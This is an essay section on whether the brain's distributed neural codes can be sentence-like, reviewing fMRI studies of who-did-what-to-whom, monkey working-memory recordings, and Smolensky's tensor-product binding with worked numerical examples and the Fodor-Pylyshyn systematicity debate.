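In 2015 Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene published two experiments on this question using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. In the first experiment, people read sentences such as "The truck hit the ball" and "The ball hit the truck", and the researchers trained a decoder to tell the two meanings apart. They grouped active sentences with passive ones of the same meaning, so the decoder couldn't rely on which noun came first.

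The decoder succeeded in the left mid-superior temporal cortex, a strip along the upper part of the left temporal lobe. Faculty of Language (2015), a linguistics blog, reports an accuracy of about 57%, where guessing would give 50%. The decoder did about as well in a region of the right hemisphere, but only activity in the left region predicted the response of the amygdala, which is involved in emotion and responded more to a grandfather kicking a baby than to a baby kicking a grandfather. Frankland and Greene took this as a sign that the rest of the brain uses the information in the left region. This is better evidence of use than decoding alone, though it is still a correlation.

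Readers almost never confuse these sentences, so 57% looks poor for a region that is supposed to encode the difference. Faculty of Language suggests that the scanner is too coarse to pick up the whole signal. That is plausible, since Yale Scientific reports that the researchers mapped activity in small regions of roughly a million neurons each. A measurement this coarse also can't show how individual neurons mark the roles.

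In the second experiment, 25 people read sentences built from four nouns (dog, cat, girl and man) and five verbs. The researchers trained one decoder to identify the agent and another to identify the patient, using sentences with four of the verbs, and tested both on sentences with the fifth. For example, the agent decoder might learn the brain activity for "dog" as agent from sentences about scratching and bumping, then have to recognize it in "the dog chased the man". Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The agent decoder did better than that using activity in one part of the left temporal region, and the patient decoder did so using activity in a neighbouring part.

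Frankland told the Harvard Gazette (2015) that the reuse of patterns across sentences suggests that the brain uses them as symbols to compose new thoughts. His dissertation, *Man Bites Dog* (Frankland, Greene and colleagues, 2015), compares the two areas to data registers, the fixed places in a computer's processor that hold changing values. In this analogy, one register holds the answer to "Who did it?" and the other holds the answer to "To whom was it done?"

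The experiment does not quite establish this. The decoders generalized across verbs, but nobody tested whether they generalized across roles. The pattern for "dog" in the agent area may have nothing in common with the pattern for "dog" in the patient area. If so, the brain would have one feature for dog-as-agent and another for dog-as-patient, the arrangement that Fodor and Pylyshyn said could not explain systematicity. It is also unclear what the patterns encode about each noun. Frankland and colleagues found no evidence that they reflect its sound or its meaning.

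A neural network could supply the missing link between the roles. *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* describes a simulated network in which one population of neurons encodes each word the same way whatever its role, and other populations represent the roles. To make "truck" the agent, the network forms a group of linked neurons in the agent population and connects it to the group for "truck" in the word population. In simulations of the 2015 experiments, the modellers expected to decode a word's role from the role populations but not from the word population. The scans therefore fit a network of this kind, but they do not show that the brain contains one.

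### Broad and narrow roles

*Two Ways to Build a Thought* (Frankland and Greene, 2020) reports a larger experiment on how general the brain's roles are. A broad role, such as agent, applies to many verbs. A narrow role belongs to one verb, so the woman in "the woman chased the dog" is represented as the chaser rather than just as the one who acted. The study used data from 48 people, who each read 240 different sentences about animals, such as "the crow surprised the moose". The researchers chose combinations that returned no results in a Google search, so the participants had probably never seen them. The researchers fitted statistical models to 200 of the sentences and used the models to predict the brain's response to the other 40.

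They found both kinds of role, but in different places. Activity in a region at the front of the brain, near the midline, fitted the narrow-role model and distinguished sentences from their reversals. Activity in the left temporal region fitted the broad-role model better, although the evidence was weaker because in one test the model's success fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

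The experiment also separated roles in an event from grammatical roles. The animal that has the experience is the object of the verb in "the hawk frightened the moose" (the moose) but the subject in "the hawk noticed the moose" (the hawk). A model that grouped nouns by their part in the event predicted activity in the temporal region, but one that grouped them as subjects and objects did not. This suggests that the region represents what happened and not just how the sentence describes it, though the difference between the two models was not itself significant.

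The new data gave less support to the idea of separate registers. The agent and patient areas appeared in the same layout as before, but a direct comparison did not show that each area was specialized for its own role. Frankland and Greene accept that these results are not evidence for role-selective regions. The left temporal cortex is therefore reasonably likely to carry information about who did what to whom, but it is much less certain that it represents agents and patients in separate places.

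Studies with pictures and videos suggest that the brain also marks roles outside language. *Identifying thematic roles from neural representations* reports that decoders could tell from brain activity whether an animal in a short video was the agent or the patient, for instance whether a rabbit was punching a monkey or the other way round. They were right 66% of the time even for people whose data was not used in training. Wurm and Caramazza (2019), in *Distinct roles of temporal and frontoparietal cortex in representing actions*, found that part of the left temporal cortex represents actions in a similar way whether people see them or read about them. Whether an action was directed at a person or an object helped predict how activity patterns in this region were organized. The brain's specialized language areas also respond when people think about events in pictures, but *The Language Network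 Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* concludes that people can understand such events without these areas.

Brain damage shows what people lose when an area stops working, which scanning cannot show. *Distinct neural correlates of morphosyntactic and thematic comprehension processes in aphasia* examined 33 people with language problems after a stroke, who matched simple spoken sentences to pictures. Errors about who did what to whom were associated with damage in several left temporal and parietal areas. But the link to the middle and front of the superior temporal gyrus, close to the region that Frankland and Greene identified, disappeared once the researchers adjusted for short-term memory for speech sounds. Damage there may therefore make it harder to remember a sentence long enough to match it to a picture, without affecting how the brain encodes the roles.

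In a separate 2020 review, Frankland and Greene related such findings to Fodor's language of thought. They proposed that temporal and prefrontal regions represent relations between concepts in a sentence-like way, while parts of another brain system use map-like representations. If they are right, step 3 is false for some human thought and perhaps true for the rest.

### Slots in a monkey's memory

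Recordings from individual neurons can show how one population of cells keeps several items apart, which fMRI cannot. In 2022 Yang Xie and colleagues recorded from thousands of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of macaque monkeys. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes the task. Six possible targets were arranged in a hexagon, and a monkey saw three of them one after another. After a delay, it had to look at the same three in the same order, so it needed to remember which target came first, second and third.

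We can picture the activity of a population as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. During the delay, the activity split into three planes (two-dimensional subspaces), one for each position in the sequence. The target at each position determined where the point lay in that position's plane. The planes were close to perpendicular, so changing the first target had little effect on where the point lay in the second plane. Within each plane, the six possible targets formed a hexagon, as they did on the screen.

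Many neurons contributed to more than one plane, so the planes were not separate groups of cells. An imaginary brain with two neurons and two slots shows how this is possible. All activity is measured relative to the baseline. The agent slot is the pattern in which both neurons rise together, and the patient slot is the pattern in which the first rises and the second falls by the same amount. John has strength 2 and Mary has strength 1.

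| Thought | First neuron | Second neuron | Agent (half the sum) | Patient (half the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John called Mary | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 (John) | 1 (Mary) |
| Mary called John | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 (Mary) | 2 (John) |

Each neuron helps encode both the agent and patient slots, so the code is distributed, but a linear readout can recover either one without interference from the other. John is encoded with the same strength in both slots, so the code marks his role without replacing him with a different item. Tensor products extend this idea to richer structures.

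Xie and colleagues found that the arrangement also held for sequences they had not used to find the planes, as one would expect from reusable slots. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* adds that such subspaces are active at the same time, so the activity at a single moment can represent the whole sequence. It also notes that in other work the subspaces were not fully independent, and that the correlations between neurons reflected the task's structure even when the animals were resting.

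The brain may also separate slots from contents when it controls its memory. *Working memory control dynamics follow principles of spatial computing* used recordings from the prefrontal cortex of five monkeys to test the idea that signals about what a task demands have a different neural source from signals about the items in memory. On this theory, the firing of individual neurons reflects both kinds of signal.

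This is the clearest case of a distributed code with slots, and it shows that a distributed code can have structure. But its slots mark positions in a sequence, such as "first" and "second", rather than roles in an event, such as the caller and the called. A sequence of targets also has no subject or predicate, so the code does not meet Piccinini's minimum for a language-like system. Someone who rejects step 3 would need to show that the brain uses similar slots for whole propositions.

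### Comparing sentences in brains and models

Researchers can look for sentence structure in the brain by comparing brain activity with models that represent sentences in different ways. James Fodor (not the philosopher Jerry Fodor), Murawski and Suzuki did this in *When word order matters* (2025), using a 7-tesla MRI scanner. Thirty people read 108 sentences four times each. The sentences came in six families, each built around a sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Within a family, some sentences added or removed details, and others swapped words between roles.

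For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain's responses were and how similar each model's representations were. They then checked whether the pairs that were most alike in the brain were also most alike in the model. This method can compare brain activity with models as different as a list of numbers and a diagram.

They concentrated on four kinds of model. The simplest averaged the embeddings of all the words in a sentence, ignoring their order. The second was a set of transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. The third, which they call a hybrid, labelled each word with its role in the event and kept a separate vector for each role. The fourth represented a sentence as a graph, with concepts as points and the relations between them as labelled links.

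Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, even the word-averaging model matched the brain to some extent, because most sentences contain different words. The 918 pairs within the six families are more informative, since those sentences share most of their words. The brain data come from areas that respond to language, and the human ratings from a separate online study in which 502 people judged how similar the sentences were in meaning. In the revised version of May 2026, the correlations for the 918 pairs were as follows:

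| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Hybrid, with a vector for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Graph of relations | 0.047 | 0.533 |

A negative correlation means that the sentence pairs a model represents as most alike tend to be less alike in the brain. The word-averaging model represents two sentences almost identically if they contain the same words in swapped roles, but the brain's responses to such sentences differ more. The models that mark roles explicitly matched the brain responses better than the transformers did, and the transformers matched them better than the word average.

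*eLife*'s published assessment rates the finding as valuable and the evidence as solid. Its reservations are that the sentences are highly controlled and that some analyses could be more thorough. Separating structure from vocabulary required artificial sentences, but the results may not hold for ordinary reading or conversation.

There are also reasons to be cautious about these results. The correlation of 0.070 is very small, though this is probably partly due to noise in the scans. More surprisingly, people's ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the brain data for these pairs. If the brain measure mainly reflected meaning, the ratings should have matched it well. The graph model also fitted the visual cortex better than the language areas, which suggests that some of the match may come from how the sentences looked on the screen. However, the ranking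 of the four models stayed the same under a strict control for visual similarity.

Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine information about who did what to whom into a representation of the whole sentence in the way the brain does. The study does not show that transformers fail to represent this information. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the same 918 pairs, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with the human ones, higher than that of any model in the table.

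The more important result for step 3 is that the hybrid and the graph matched the brain about equally well, with no significant difference between their correlations. The graph consists of discrete items in labelled relations, much like a classical symbol structure. The hybrid has a vector in each role, which is closer to the monkeys' slots. The experiment therefore favours models that mark roles, but it can't show whether the brain marks them with discrete symbols or with patterns.

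### Understanding a sentence without believing it

None of these experiments measured belief. The people who read "the crow surprised the moose" had no reason to think it had happened. They could answer a question such as "Did the hawk approach something?" just by remembering what the sentence described. The amygdala's response to the kicked baby does not show belief either, since people also react emotionally to events in novels.

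Some psychologists think understanding and believing are closely connected. In 1990 Daniel Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone taught people made-up facts, such as "A monishna is a star", and told them after each one whether it was true or false. Sometimes participants had to respond to a tone just after learning this. The interruption made them more likely to remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false. Gilbert concluded that people at first believe whatever they understand, and reject it only with further effort. If so, scans of people reading sentences would capture a brief kind of belief. But in 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues found no such effect when it was informative to learn that a statement was false, so people can apparently understand at least some sentences without believing them.

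In 2008 Sam Harris, Sameer Sheth and Mark Cohen compared belief with disbelief by scanning 14 adults as they judged statements true, false or undecidable. The statements covered subjects including mathematics, geography, ethics and religion. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain, was more active when people judged a statement true than when they judged it false. In 2009 Harris and colleagues found the same difference in 15 committed Christians and 15 nonbelievers, for both religious and nonreligious statements.

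These results suggest that accepting a statement has something in common across very different topics. They do not isolate belief perfectly, because accepting a statement may also be easier or more pleasant than rejecting it. They also provide almost no evidence about the format in which the brain holds the content, because averaging over many statements removes whatever is specific to each one, including any sentence structure. The same results could occur if the brain held the content as a sentence, a map or an image and merely marked it as accepted.

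*Predicting the knowledge-recklessness distinction in the human brain* (2017) has a similar limitation. It used brain scans to predict, with high accuracy, whether people were in a state of knowledge or recklessness, as criminal law defines them. These states differ in how certain people are of a fact, so the study does not show how their brains represented the fact itself.

To learn about the format of beliefs, researchers would have to vary both who did what to whom and whether participants believe it. They could give people evidence that John called Mary, or that Mary called John, and then train a decoder to tell agent from patient using only sentences the participants believed. If the decoder also worked for sentences they disbelieved, belief and disbelief would seem to involve the same structured content with a different attitude towards it. Fodor's account predicts this, because the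 same inner sentence can have different functions in the mind. But a vector code with slots could produce the same result, so the experiment would test whether beliefs have structure, but not whether that structure consists of discrete symbols.

### From activity to storage

Even a successful experiment of this kind would study beliefs only while people were thinking about them. Xie's monkeys had to keep a sequence in mind for a short delay and could then forget it. Ann's brain could store her lasting belief that John called Mary in a form without separate slots for agent and patient, and rebuild the slots whenever she thinks about the call.

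The 2020 experiment by Frankland and Greene hints that storage may differ from active thought. In part of the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories, sentences that shared a narrow role, such as "the moose surprised the hawk" and "the moose surprised the cow", produced less similar activity than other sentences did. The prefrontal region instead reused the shared part. The better the model predicted the prefrontal response to a sentence, the worse it predicted the hippocampal one. Keeping similar events apart would help a person remember them without mixing them up, but it would also hide the common parts that make sentences systematic. Frankland and Greene did not test what participants remembered later, so the result does not show how the brain stores a sentence, let alone a belief.

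## Building sentence structure from distributed patterns

The imaginary two-neuron brain in the previous section represented each person by a single number, 2 for John and 1 for Mary. A real population code would use a pattern of activity for each. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) worked out how to assign such patterns to roles. He began this work as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who held that a network can have structured representations only if it implements a classical symbol system. His method is a good test of step 3, the claim that distributed codes are not sentence-like, because readers can check a small case by hand.

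### Multiplying fillers by roles

In Smolensky's method, fillers such as John and Mary and roles such as caller and called are all vectors. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role. The resulting grid of products is the tensor product of the two vectors, and its symbol is ⊗. We then add the grids together:

John called Mary = John ⊗ caller + Mary ⊗ called

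Suppose John is (0.6, 0.8), Mary is (0.8, −0.6), caller is (1, 1) and called is (1, −1). Each grid then has two rows of two numbers:

| Pattern | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as caller | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Mary as called | 0.8, −0.8 | −0.6, 0.6 |
| **John called Mary** (the sum) | 1.4, −0.2 | 0.2, 1.4 |
| Mary as caller | 0.8, 0.8 | −0.6, −0.6 |
| John as called | 0.6, −0.6 | 0.8, −0.8 |
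| **Mary called John** (the sum) | 1.4, 0.2 | 0.2, −1.4 |

In a network, each entry in a grid is the activity of one unit. To find out who made the call, we multiply each row by the caller vector, number by number, and add up the products in each row. For "John called Mary", the top row gives 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 and the bottom row gives 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.6. We then halve (1.2, 1.6), because the caller vector multiplied by itself gives 2, and get (0.6, 0.8), which is John. The called vector gives (1.6, −1.2), and half of that is Mary. We can also find John's role by multiplying the columns by his vector, which gives (1, 1), the caller vector.

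The left-hand column is 1.4 and 0.2 in both sentences. It is John plus Mary, which is the same in either order, so it cannot distinguish the two thoughts. The right-hand column is John minus Mary in one sentence and Mary minus John in the other, so it shows who called whom.

Every entry in the sum mixes John and Mary, so no single entry stands for John. The 1.4 in the top left corner, for example, is 0.6 from John plus 0.8 from Mary. John's pair of numbers, (0.6, 0.8), does not appear as a row or column of the sum. This is a fully distributed code by the definition in step 2, yet it marks roles, and John has the same vector whichever role he fills.

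Smolensky proved that this kind of recovery is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If the role vectors are also perpendicular, as they are here, each one can serve as its own reading key. Otherwise, reading with a role vector also returns part of the other fillers. For example, if the vector for called were (1, 0), reading with the caller vector would return John plus half of Mary, and we would need a separate key, (0, 1), to get John alone.

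Role vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles. The verb also needs a role, so a fuller version would use role vectors of at least three numbers and bind calling to the predicate role. Accuracy falls gradually when a code uses more roles than its vectors can keep independent. With random role vectors of 100 numbers, Smolensky's formula gives an average leak of about 8% from each of the other roles, and the combined leaks become as large as the right answer only after about 13 bindings.

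### Keeping the patterns small

A whole sentence can fill a role, as "John called Mary" does in "Sue said that John called Mary". Binding our four-number grid to a two-number role gives eight numbers, and embedding the result again gives sixteen. Tensor products can therefore represent sentences inside sentences, but the number of units grows with every level.

Vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods that grew out of Smolensky's, avoid this by compressing each binding back to the length of the original vectors. One simple version multiplies filler and role number by number. John as caller is (0.6, 0.8), Mary as called is (0.8, 0.6), and "John called Mary" is their sum, (1.4, 1.4). These two numbers are the diagonal of the full grid. "Mary called John" is (1.4, −1.4), so the code still distinguishes the two sentences.

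The squeezing loses information. Multiplying (1.4, 1.4) by the caller vector leaves it unchanged, and the result equals John plus a remainder of (0.8, 0.6). A system that uses such a code therefore needs a clean-up step that compares the noisy result with every stored item. Multiplying matching numbers and adding the products gives a score of 1.96 for John and 0.28 for Mary, so the system picks John. Practical versions use vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and with random vectors of that length, a remainder is very unlikely to resemble a stored item.

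Stewart and Eliasmith note in *Compositionality and biologically plausible models* that a vector of this kind may not contain its constituents explicitly. Chalmers still counts vector symbolic architectures as one way to have sentence-like representations without classical symbols. Whether he is justified depends on what it takes for a representation to have parts.

### Containing parts and yielding parts

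In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1989) distinguished two senses of "having parts". In a concatenative scheme, every complex expression physically contains its constituents, as the formula "(P&Q)" contains a "P" and a "Q". A merely functional scheme lacks this feature but has general and reliable procedures for building complex expressions from their constituents and for recovering those constituents.

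Van Gelder's example of a merely functional scheme comes from Kurt Gödel's method of turning logical formulas into numbers. If the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the letter P has the number 5, the formula "not P" gets the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factoring 1944 into primes recovers the exponents 3 and 5, but neither digit appears in "1944". A tensor product is functional in the same way. Van Gelder concludes that a representation of something structured need not itself have that structure, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn left this class of representations out of their argument.

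The distinction is less sharp for activity patterns than for written symbols. If the vectors for John and Mary stay the same but caller becomes (1, 0) and called becomes (0, 1), "John called Mary" has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The left-hand column is now exactly John's vector, and the right-hand column is Mary's. Each person has a separate pool of units, much like the registers that Frankland and colleagues proposed for agents and patients. This version is concatenative by van Gelder's definition, although each person is still a pattern over several units, and it differs from the earlier version only in its role vectors.

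Smolensky points out that if every unit just adds up its weighted inputs, networks that use the two versions can behave identically. Damage affects them differently, though. If the unit in the top left corner fails in the version with registers, John's vector drops to (0, 0.8) and Mary's is unchanged. In the version with mixed entries, John's becomes (−0.1, 0.8) and Mary's becomes (0.1, −0.6), so both are damaged. The two versions can also differ in what a network learns easily, and they are no longer equivalent once units respond nonlinearly, as neurons do. Which version a brain uses is therefore a real question, but the answer is a modest basis for deciding whether a system has beliefs at all.

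### Turning active sentences into passive ones

So far we have only put sentences together and taken them apart. Thinking also requires operations that respond to structure, such as an inference that depends on who called whom. Van Gelder admitted in 1989 that connectionists had barely begun to build such operations. He suggested that the best argument for the classical view might be that connectionists would never build them in general.

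In 1990 Chalmers used five names and five uninflected verbs to make 125 active sentences, such as "John love Michael", and the 125 matching passives, such as "Michael is love by John". He encoded them with a recursive auto-associative memory, a network that Jordan Pollack had designed. The network receives several word patterns at once, passes them through a narrow middle layer and learns to reproduce them as output. The activity of the middle layer, 13 numbers in this case, serves as a compressed code. For longer structures, the network compresses some parts first and then takes the result as input along with the rest. Van Gelder says that close analysis of Pollack's codes finds nothing in them that could count as tokens of the original words.

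Chalmers then trained a second network to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence into the 13 numbers for its passive, without decoding the sentence into words. He trained this network on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50, and it transformed all 50 correctly.

Those 50 were new to the second network, but the encoder had already learned every sentence. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, a follow-up, notes that the encoder generalized poorly when Chalmers trained it on only a random sample. The follow-up attributes this to the codes he chose for individual words rather than to Pollack's architecture, and reaches 100% generalization with different codes.

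Our example shows that the second network need not pick out the individual words in its middle layer. We can turn "John called Mary" into "Mary called John" by reversing the signs of the two entries in the right-hand column. The rows (1.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 1.4) become (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −1.4), as in the table. The same operation swaps caller and called for any two people, and neither person's vector appears on its own at any stage. If the two roles were subject and object, this swap would be most of what a passive requires.

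The sentences in the experiment were far simpler than human language. They all had one of two forms, and with only five names, a random set of 75 sentences almost certainly contained every name in every position. Fodor and Pylyshyn would want to know whether a network trained on sentences with Helen only as a subject could also process sentences with Helen as an object. Chalmers's result counters the narrower claim that no operation can respond to the structure of a distributed code without first extracting the parts.

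### Whether a recoverable part can cause anything

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin reply to Smolensky with a dilemma. Either his networks do not explain systematicity, or they explain it through processes that respond to the constituents of mental representations, in which case they merely implement a language of thought. The next section discusses implementation. Fodor and McLaughlin argue on causal grounds that his networks do not explain systematicity.

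When a classical system represents the sentence "John called Mary", the symbol for John is present and can help cause what happens next. When a network represents the sentence with a tensor product, its units have the activities 1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. John's vector, (0.6, 0.8), is not present and can only be calculated from those activities. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that the components of a tensor product have no causal powers of their own. If so, the components cannot explain why thoughts about John have similar effects, just as the exponent 5 in 1944 = 2³ × 3⁵ cannot explain how a reader responds to the numeral "1944".

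The network can respond to John as the caller even though John's vector is not there. Suppose the four units feed another neuron, with weights of 0.3 and 0.3 on the top row and 0.4 and 0.4 on the bottom row. For "John called Mary", the neuron's total input is 0.42 − 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.56 = 1. For "Mary called John", it is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.08 − 0.56 = 0. The total remains 1 whoever John calls. The neuron therefore responds to John as caller, even in sentences it has never received before, without the network first reconstructing John's vector.

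A loudspeaker playing a chord is similar. Its cone is in only one position at any moment, and no piece of its movement is the low note by itself. Yet a wine glass tuned to that note will ring when the chord contains it and not otherwise. Most people would say that the low note made the glass ring. Someone who insists that only the cone's total movement is a cause can say the same about the four units, but that objection is about how to talk about causes, and the network's behaviour is equally systematic either way.

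According to Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Smolensky later held that the vectors encode classical trees, the branching diagrams that show how a sentence divides into phrases. The structure of the trees was supposed to explain compositionality without causing anything. Fodor thought that this explained nothing, and he seems right if the trees really have no effects. The reply above does not rely on the trees, because it appeals to the activities of the four units, which are causes on anyone's view.

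Fodor and McLaughlin had two further objections, which Guarini (1996) sets out and answers in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*. One is that a vector has no unique decomposition. We would also get our grid for "John called Mary" by putting (1.4, 0.2) in the role (1, 0) and (−0.2, 1.4) in the role (0, 1), so the four numbers alone don't determine that the grid is about John. Guarini replies that a string of letters has no unique decomposition either. A classical machine divides "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces, rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", because its designers built it to treat spaces as boundaries. Similarly, a tensor product network has particular role vectors built into its connections.

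The other complaint is that connectionism does not guarantee systematicity, since one could wire a network so that it can represent that John called Mary only if it can also represent something unrelated. Guarini accepts this about networks in general but denies it for tensor product networks. Once such a network has vectors for the people and the roles, multiplication and addition work the same way for every combination. The classical view has a similar limit, because one could build a symbol system whose grammar allowed "John" only as a subject, and it would not be systematic. On either view, the particular rules of combination guarantee systematicity, and using symbols or vectors is not enough.

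Guarini does not think that tensor products vindicate the language of thought hypothesis. He takes the hypothesis to require that constituents be physically present, so it would be false if human minds used tensor products. He adds that people could still think by standing in relations to inner representations, with vectors rather than sentences expressing the propositions. The lower of Fodor's two layers could therefore survive without the upper one. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* disagrees about the same models, arguing that the networks of Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers are not counterexamples to a language of thought. The disagreement is largely about how strictly to take the word "language" rather than what the networks can do.

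### Whether John stays the same in both roles

More recently, in *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum grant that the parts of a tensor product can be recovered, but object that they lose their identity while combined. This would be a serious problem, because a sentence-like code needs the same representation of John in "John called Mary" and "Mary called John".

The claim is right if we compare only the raw grids. We can measure the similarity of two grids by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For John as caller and John as called, this gives 0.36 − 0.36 + 0.64 − 0.64 = 0. John as caller and Mary as called also score 0. So in a system that compared only raw activity, John as caller would be no more similar to John as called than to Mary as called. That is uncomfortably close to having two unrelated features for John, the arrangement that Fodor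 and Pylyshyn rejected.

But reading the grids with the role vectors shows that the claim is wrong. The caller vector returns John's vector, (0.6, 0.8), from "John called Mary", and the called vector returns the same vector from "Mary called John". This would not be possible with two unrelated features, because no general rule would lead from them to a common item. The zero similarity also comes partly from our choice of perpendicular role vectors. With (2, 1) for caller and (2, −1) for called, John in one role would overlap with John in the other by 60%, but we could no longer use the role vectors themselves to read the grids.

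Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, support the objection with evidence from human judgments. People rate things that share a role, such as a fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin, as similar even if they otherwise have little in common. In a tensor product, the similarity of two bindings is the similarity of the fillers multiplied by the similarity of the roles. If the fillers, cactus and penguin, have nothing in common, the result is zero even though they share the role "fuzzy". Martin and Doumas conclude that a brain that binds by multiplication could not achieve the compositionality of human thought.

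This is good evidence that people don't judge similarity simply by comparing raw tensor products. It is weaker evidence against tensor products themselves, because a brain could first work out which role the penguin fills, as we did for John, and then compare the results. Other methods of binding might also explain the judgments more simply, for example by keeping the patterns for role and filler separate and linking them through the timing of their activity. Such a code would also be distributed, so showing that the brain doesn't use Smolensky's code would do little to support step 3.

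### What "distributed" rules out

A distributed code has no dedicated unit for each item, but the term rules out little else. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn got this point wrong. Their main example was a network with one unit per concept, which cannot mark which role each concept plays because it can only switch on the units for the concepts involved. They then said, with very little argument, that spreading each concept over several units would make no difference.

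Chalmers shows that this extension must contain a mistake. If it worked, it would prove that no network can combine meanings by rule, including a network that implements a Turing machine, the abstract computer on which the theory of computation rests. It would also suggest that the brain cannot combine meanings, since the brain is like a connectionist network in many respects, yet the brain certainly does so. He traces the mistake to the assumption that each concept is confined to one place. In a distributed code, the pattern for John can change with John's role, as it does in our grids. As Chalmers says, this only makes structure possible, and many early networks did not take advantage of it.

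A distributed code can even have discrete parts. Chalmers gives the example of language models, which represent a sentence as a sequence of separate vectors for its words. The version of our grid with separate columns for John and Mary also has discrete parts.

When a code spreads roles as well as fillers across its units, it no longer has discrete parts. Nobody can find John by picking out some of the units, so the code fails the classical requirement that constituents be physically present. According to step 2, each neuron takes part in many representations, but that is true whether or not the roles are spread out too. To reach step 3, even in the strong sense of "sentence-like", a proponent of the parity argument would have to show that the brain mixes its roles together and has no registers, and recordings and scans have not settled that so far. In the weak sense, a code need only mark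 who did what to whom and reuse its elements. Four units and some multiplication can do this, so step 3 does not follow from step 2 in this sense either.

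## The reply that neurons implement mental sentences

Even if recordings eventually show that the brain mixes its roles as thoroughly as Smolensky's grids do, defenders of the classical version can keep it. They can say that neurons implement mental sentences as transistors implement a computer program, and that we can learn very little from the transistors' voltages about which symbols the program uses. On this view, step 2 of the parity argument is true but irrelevant.

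### Distributed storage in an ordinary computer

Fodor and Pylyshyn recommend testing claims about brains and symbols by asking whether the same claim is true of a VAX, a common computer of the time. Physically, a VAX is a network in which electrical excitation spreads and elements change state near a threshold, which is also a fair description of a brain. Yet a VAX can run a program that works on sentences. Two neighbouring words of a sentence may be stored in distant parts of its memory, because the program only needs a reliable way to get from one to the next.

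A computer can also have distributed storage in the sense of step 2. Suppose a program uses the number 5 for John and 3 for Mary, and has to remember that John called Mary. The computer could store the numbers' sum, 8, in one memory cell and their difference, 2, in another. Each cell then helps represent both people, like the neurons in the imaginary two-neuron brain. The computer recovers the caller by taking half of 8 + 2, which is 5, and the person called by taking half of 8 − 2, which is 3. The program's steps involve only 5 and 3. This machine is classical even though its memory is distributed, because the 5 is physically present each time the program acts on it, whereas John's vector need never appear by itself in a tensor product network.

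Even if this reply is right, neuroscience could still show that the classical theory is false. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that symbols must correspond to real physical structures in the brain, and that these structures must cause behaviour. The same physical relation between brain states must also hold whenever one symbol is part of another. For example, the relation that joins the states for A and B in "A and B" must also join the state for "A and B" to the state for C in "(A and B) and C". The relation could be as hard to spot as the sums and differences in the earlier example, but if the brain has no such relation, the theory is false.

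### The same reply for a machine

A critic who accepts the implementation reply for people can't conclude that a language model has no inner sentences just because it, too, spreads information over many units. If patterns over neurons can implement mental sentences, so can patterns over a model's units. To show that the model fails the sentence standard, the critic would need evidence about how it processes those patterns, and the same goes for people.

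Running on a digital computer doesn't show that the model has inner sentences, either. The chips do process discrete symbols, but those symbols stand for connection weights and activity levels rather than for John and Mary. As Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, a VAX computer can simulate a machine with an architecture quite unlike its own. A language model is a network that a digital computer simulates, and that network may or may not implement a system of sentences.

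The implementation reply therefore defends human beliefs against step 4 in a way that also supports the case for machine beliefs. It removes one quick argument that machines lack mental sentences, though it doesn't show that they have them.

### How hardware can rule out a program

Piccinini objects that the reply leaves out a level. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast a system's algorithms and representations with their physical implementation, but he places computational architecture between the two. For a computer that multiplies numbers, the levels are as follows:

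| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Multiplying two numbers |
| Algorithm and representations | Finding partial products from the digits and adding them up |
| Architecture | A processor and a memory built from logic gates |
| Hardware | Microchips, vacuum tubes or electrical relays |

A logic gate is a component with a simple rule, such as giving the output 1 only if both inputs are 1. Engineers can build logic gates from very different materials, but a digital processor can't work without them. The transistors in an old radio are much like those in an early computer, but they can't run a program because they aren't wired to form a digital processor. In the same way, Piccinini argues, if the brain's neurons do not form an architecture that can process classical symbols, then the brain does not process them. We can't tell from behaviour whether the brain has such an architecture, because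 many different architectures can produce the same behaviour.

A classicist might answer that one kind of machine can simulate almost any other. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agree that hardware places almost no limit on what a machine can simulate in principle, but it does limit what the machine can do in the time available. Neurons are slow, so connectionists estimated that a mental process lasting less than a second can include only about 100 steps in sequence. One way to add two numbers is to repeatedly take 1 from the second and add it to the first, until the second reaches 0. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million rounds, yet most people know the answer within a second, so they must be using some other method.

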